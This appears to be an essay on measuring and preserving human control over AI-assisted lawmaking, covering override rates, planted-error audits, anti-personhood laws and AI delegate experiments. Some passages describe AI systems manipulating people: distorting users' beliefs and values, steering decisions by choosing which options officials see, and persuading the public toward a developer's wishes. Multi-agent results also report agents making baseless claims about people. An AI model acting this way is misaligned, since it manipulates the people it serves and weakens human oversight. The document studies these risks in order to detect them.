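AI's role in law and policy gives some idea of how far implicit control has weakened. Researchers measure how much text in several legislatures is written by AI, but it would be more useful to know what officials do with AI's advice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Even these figures can mislead, because an official who overrides 1% of recommendations might be carefully checking an excellent system or approving almost everything without checking.

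*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing whether officials' approval is meaningful by sending them some cases they ought to reject. If they catch 18 of 20 planted errors, it probably is. A commenter replied that this test would mainly catch the kinds of failure somebody had expected, and that officials may notice a problem but do nothing because they fear liability.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there are no widely accepted measures of how much decision-making people have lost. They propose looking at the smallest groups that can settle a matter by agreeing. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form such a group. If AIs held two of the seats, every group would still include a person, but if they held three, they could decide everything among themselves, and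 the two remaining people could decide nothing without an AI.

But suppose the five people keep their seats, and an AI picks which three of 200 proposals they see. All ten groups are still human, yet the AI has made most of the decision. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. It is hard to detect because people don't know to look for options they never saw. RAND is now developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decision-making.

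The complexity of legislation indicates whether people could follow the law without AI's help. Anyone can count pages, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has counted words such as "shall" and "must" in US regulations. But a law may be long because its subject is complicated, and a short one may leave the hard questions to an agency's AI. Ohio used an AI tool to help remove 2.2 million words from its code, which improved its score on these counts whether or not anyone understood the cuts. A more informative test would be to ask legislators, just before they vote, what a bill would do in ten specific cases, though few would volunteer to take it.

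Streaming services publish some figures on what music people listen to, but no comparable count exists across all media. The human-made share of listening could stay high while an AI recommender decided which human songs anyone heard, or fall because musicians had adopted AI as an instrument. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* distinguishes artists who can realise a particular vision from those who can only choose among what AI offers. Software that detects AI-made music can't identify this difference, but interviews with artists might reveal it.

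Asking people whether they feel in control can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. Anthropic reports that potentially disempowering conversations are becoming more common, and that users tend to like them at the time but rated them poorly when they seemed to have acted on what the AI told them.

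The last indicator, whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes, is closest to the working definition of human influence. A Greek pilot, *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), compares ministers' promises with the laws that followed. The pilot used AI to check the laws, but the researchers picked three promises per law by hand and call the results exploratory. A government could also get a perfect score by promising only what its AI advisers had proposed.

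### Does policy still move when people change their minds?

A better test would be whether policy changes after public preferences change. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) tested this in US states from 1936 to 2014, before ChatGPT existed. It used poll answers from about 1.5 million people on more than 300 issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. Its yearly measure of state policy came from Caughey and Warshaw (2016), who built it from 148 policies. Policy followed opinion, and more strongly after 1972. This was mostly because incumbents adapted to voters, rather than because another party replaced them.

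The national evidence also looks more encouraging than it did when Gilens and Page wrote in 2014. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reanalysed their 1,779 proposals. In earlier work, Gilens looked only at proposals where the support of rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. This restriction can hide influence, even though it seems a natural way to separate the two groups.

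A commenter on Gelman's *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), a blog post about Enns's paper, gives an example. Suppose lawmakers give the poor and the rich equal weight. One proposal has the support of 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich, and another has the reverse. Both average 50% support, so they are equally likely to pass. Someone who compared only these two proposals would see that the second was no more likely to pass despite having more support from the poor, and might conclude that the poor had no influence. The rich would seem powerless too in this example, but in Gilens's data other patterns made them look influential.

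Enns also rejects the statistical model in the 2014 paper, because its results depend heavily on an uncertain correction for polling errors. Like earlier critics, he thinks the two groups' preferences are too similar to separate. But policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole about as strongly as it followed those of business groups. These studies can't measure how much influence billionaires had, because the "affluent" in them are people like a family of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earning about $155,000 a year.

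To test the effect of AI, researchers could estimate a simple equation for different places and periods:

chance that a proposal becomes law = α + β × public support

Here α is the chance of passing with no public support, and β is how much that chance rises as support rises. Suppose that before AI, ten more points of support made a proposal five points more likely to pass within four years, so β was 0.5. If β then fell to 0.1 in states where AI did most of the drafting and comment reading, but stayed near 0.5 elsewhere, people had probably lost influence in the first group. The test would need several kinds of data:

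- Polls that repeat the same questions in every state. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) offers a way to estimate state opinion on several issues at once.
- A record of which proposals passed.
- A record of how much each legislature and agency relied on AI, which hardly exists yet.
- The positions of interest groups, including AI companies.
- Open questions about what people want changed, because ordinary polls mostly ask about proposals that are already on the agenda.

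This test has two serious weaknesses. If AI persuaded people to want whatever its developer wanted, β would stay high. Researchers could partly check for this by comparing ordinary polls with deliberative polls. The test is also slow, because large policy changes build up over many years, as Caughey and Warshaw found. By the time β had clearly fallen, people might have little power left to respond.

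AI also makes possible a quicker test, which would take days instead of decades. An agency could take an old rulemaking, make a copy in which the commenters want the opposite and give equally good reasons, and run its AI on both versions. If the AI recommended the same rule each time, the comments had no influence on its recommendation. This test would be much harder with human staff, who would remember the first version. It would not show what officials do with the recommendation.

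### A person at set points

A law could list decisions that AI may not make alone, such as signing a final rule or ordering a drone strike. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic governance, military uses and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check whether they could take decisions back from AI. An organisation can do so only if it keeps people who still know how to make those decisions.

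The automation-bias experiments suggest that having a person present isn't enough. A stricter rule could require officials to write down their own view before they see the AI's. Boudreaux does something similar when he uses AI, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

Careful review takes time. An official could review 40 proposals in a day at 12 minutes each, but would need a month at four hours each. An agency in a hurry could follow a rule requiring careful review on paper and still promote whoever approves proposals fastest. An outside auditor could help by planting errors in the proposals and publishing how many the officials caught. Even then, the AI could influence the result through the options it presents.

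### Limits on what AIs can own and spend

Some US states have tried to stop AIs from gaining power of their own. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article listed bills pending in five other states that June, including Tennessee, though *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee's bill as passed.

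Ohio's House Bill 469 would deny AIs legal personhood. It would also bar them from owning property and holding management jobs, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

If the law barred AI from owning anything, an AI couldn't build up a fortune and spend it on elections. There is no real evidence on how well such laws work, because no AI yet has a fortune. They would be fairly easy to get round. A company's human director could sign whatever an AI proposed. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could even set up a company, commit it in its founding agreement to follow a computer program, and then leave.

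These laws also don't address power concentration. In 2025 LexisNexis reported that the AI industry's new super PACs could spend more than $100 million, mostly on state races. People and companies supply that money, so a ban on spending by AIs wouldn't affect it. The First Amendment rules out most limits on companies' independent political spending. Such limits might also achieve less than supporters hope, since Caughey and Warshaw found that campaign finance rules didn't seem to affect how closely state policy followed public opinion. Their data end in 2014, though, and the state rules they studied may have been too weak to have an effect.

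The harm from denying AIs personhood depends partly on whether AIs can suffer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that legislators can't settle that question and shouldn't make a lasting decision about personhood yet. Some sponsors of bills denying personhood had other concerns, such as the Idaho legislator quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* who didn't want children "to be inferior to artificial intelligences". A state could avoid the question of consciousness by passing a ten-year ban on AIs owning companies and then reviewing it.

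### Paying people to read the bills

More staff would probably help legislators question a bill drafted by a chatbot. In a 2014 paper, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators with less experience and fewer resources relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group. The paper long predates today's chatbots, so its evidence is indirect.

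If a drafting attorney cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), the House could double its 78 drafting attorneys for $19.5 million a year, about a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on the midterms. The "token tax" that Irwin and colleagues propose could pay for this. It is a surcharge on AI output, which companies usually sell by the token, a piece of text shorter than most words. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe ten cents for every dollar consumers spent on its output.

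Staff budgets are also easy to cut, and lobbying firms can hire the best people away. New staff, like anyone else, could approve AI drafts without reading them if they have too much work. The planted errors would be a useful check on this too.

### A delegate for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would argue for people who lack the time or expertise to argue for themselves. A delegate could read every bill, find the few that affect the person it represents, and negotiate with other people's delegates. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether agents that serve different people can work together. In 77 scenarios, people shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar. Either a single agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives results for Claude Opus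 5.

| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 70% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made before the deadline, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |

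In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The separate agents failed for several reasons. With the computing budget, many did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the food orders and bookings, agents almost always passed on their users' requests, but only about half to two-thirds of the requests reached the agent placing the order in time. In more than half of the Claude teams' attempts, at least one agent made a baseless claim about a person, according to the AI that judged the transcripts.

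Simple rules helped a lot. When the platform stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of the attempts that had previously failed, compared with about 46% when the researchers reran those attempts without the rule. Clearer instructions at the clinic raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent.

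Delegates may also interfere with one another because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Groups using one model averaged 6.0 jobs. They averaged 7.25 when each agent's instructions included a different number, and 5.1 when all nine had the same number. Millions of people's delegates, if they all used the same model, might write to the same senator on the same morning.

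These results are a better argument for giving delegates good procedures, as parliaments do for their members, than for having one agent represent everybody. Paliskara and colleagues could score the computing jobs because they had decided beforehand what each was worth, but in politics people disagree about what outcomes are worth. A single agent for all citizens would have to decide whose wishes mattered more, and whoever configured it could influence every decision at once.

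Delegates would also be expensive if they negotiated at length, and rich people could afford more negotiation. Running 74 of the scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. The company that trained the delegates could bias them. To check for this, an auditor could give the same delegate to people with opposite wishes and see whether it argued equally well for both.

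### Falling behind by keeping people involved

Most of these measures make an organisation slower or more expensive. Suppose a loan officer at one bank decides every application, which takes two days, while a rival's AI answers in a minute. Many customers will switch to the rival. The first bank can drop its rule or shrink. Either way, people decide fewer loans, even if most customers would prefer a human decision if it were as fast.

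This could happen well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people's first competitors will probably be teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but the AI has distorted their human members' values, more and more important work will reflect those values.

A law that covers every bank in a country would solve the problem inside that country, though foreign banks might then gain an advantage. Erdil forecasts that countries with freer rules for AI will do better and that others will copy them, which is a version of the same problem. A country can partly avoid this by regulating AI where people use it. Irwin and colleagues designed the token tax this way so that a developer couldn't escape it by moving its data centres abroad. Their design doesn't fully deal with companies that run models on their own machines, and they acknowledge that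 countries with leading AI industries might block such a tax.

The pressure also varies between institutions. An army that waits for a human decision could lose a battle, while a legislature that spends an extra month on a bill might lose some investment, but no faster legislature can pass laws in its place. So it should be easier to keep people involved in lawmaking than in war or finance. Some checks also improve performance, as the rule about reading messages did.

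Personal AI delegates also face less obvious competition from a single agent that does the work for everyone. Suppose a city lets each public housing tenant use a personal agent to negotiate repairs, then finds that a single agent schedules repairs faster and replaces the personal ones. Tenants might welcome the change because their boilers get fixed sooner. But they would lose the only agent that answered to them, and they might not notice the loss until they disagreed with the city.
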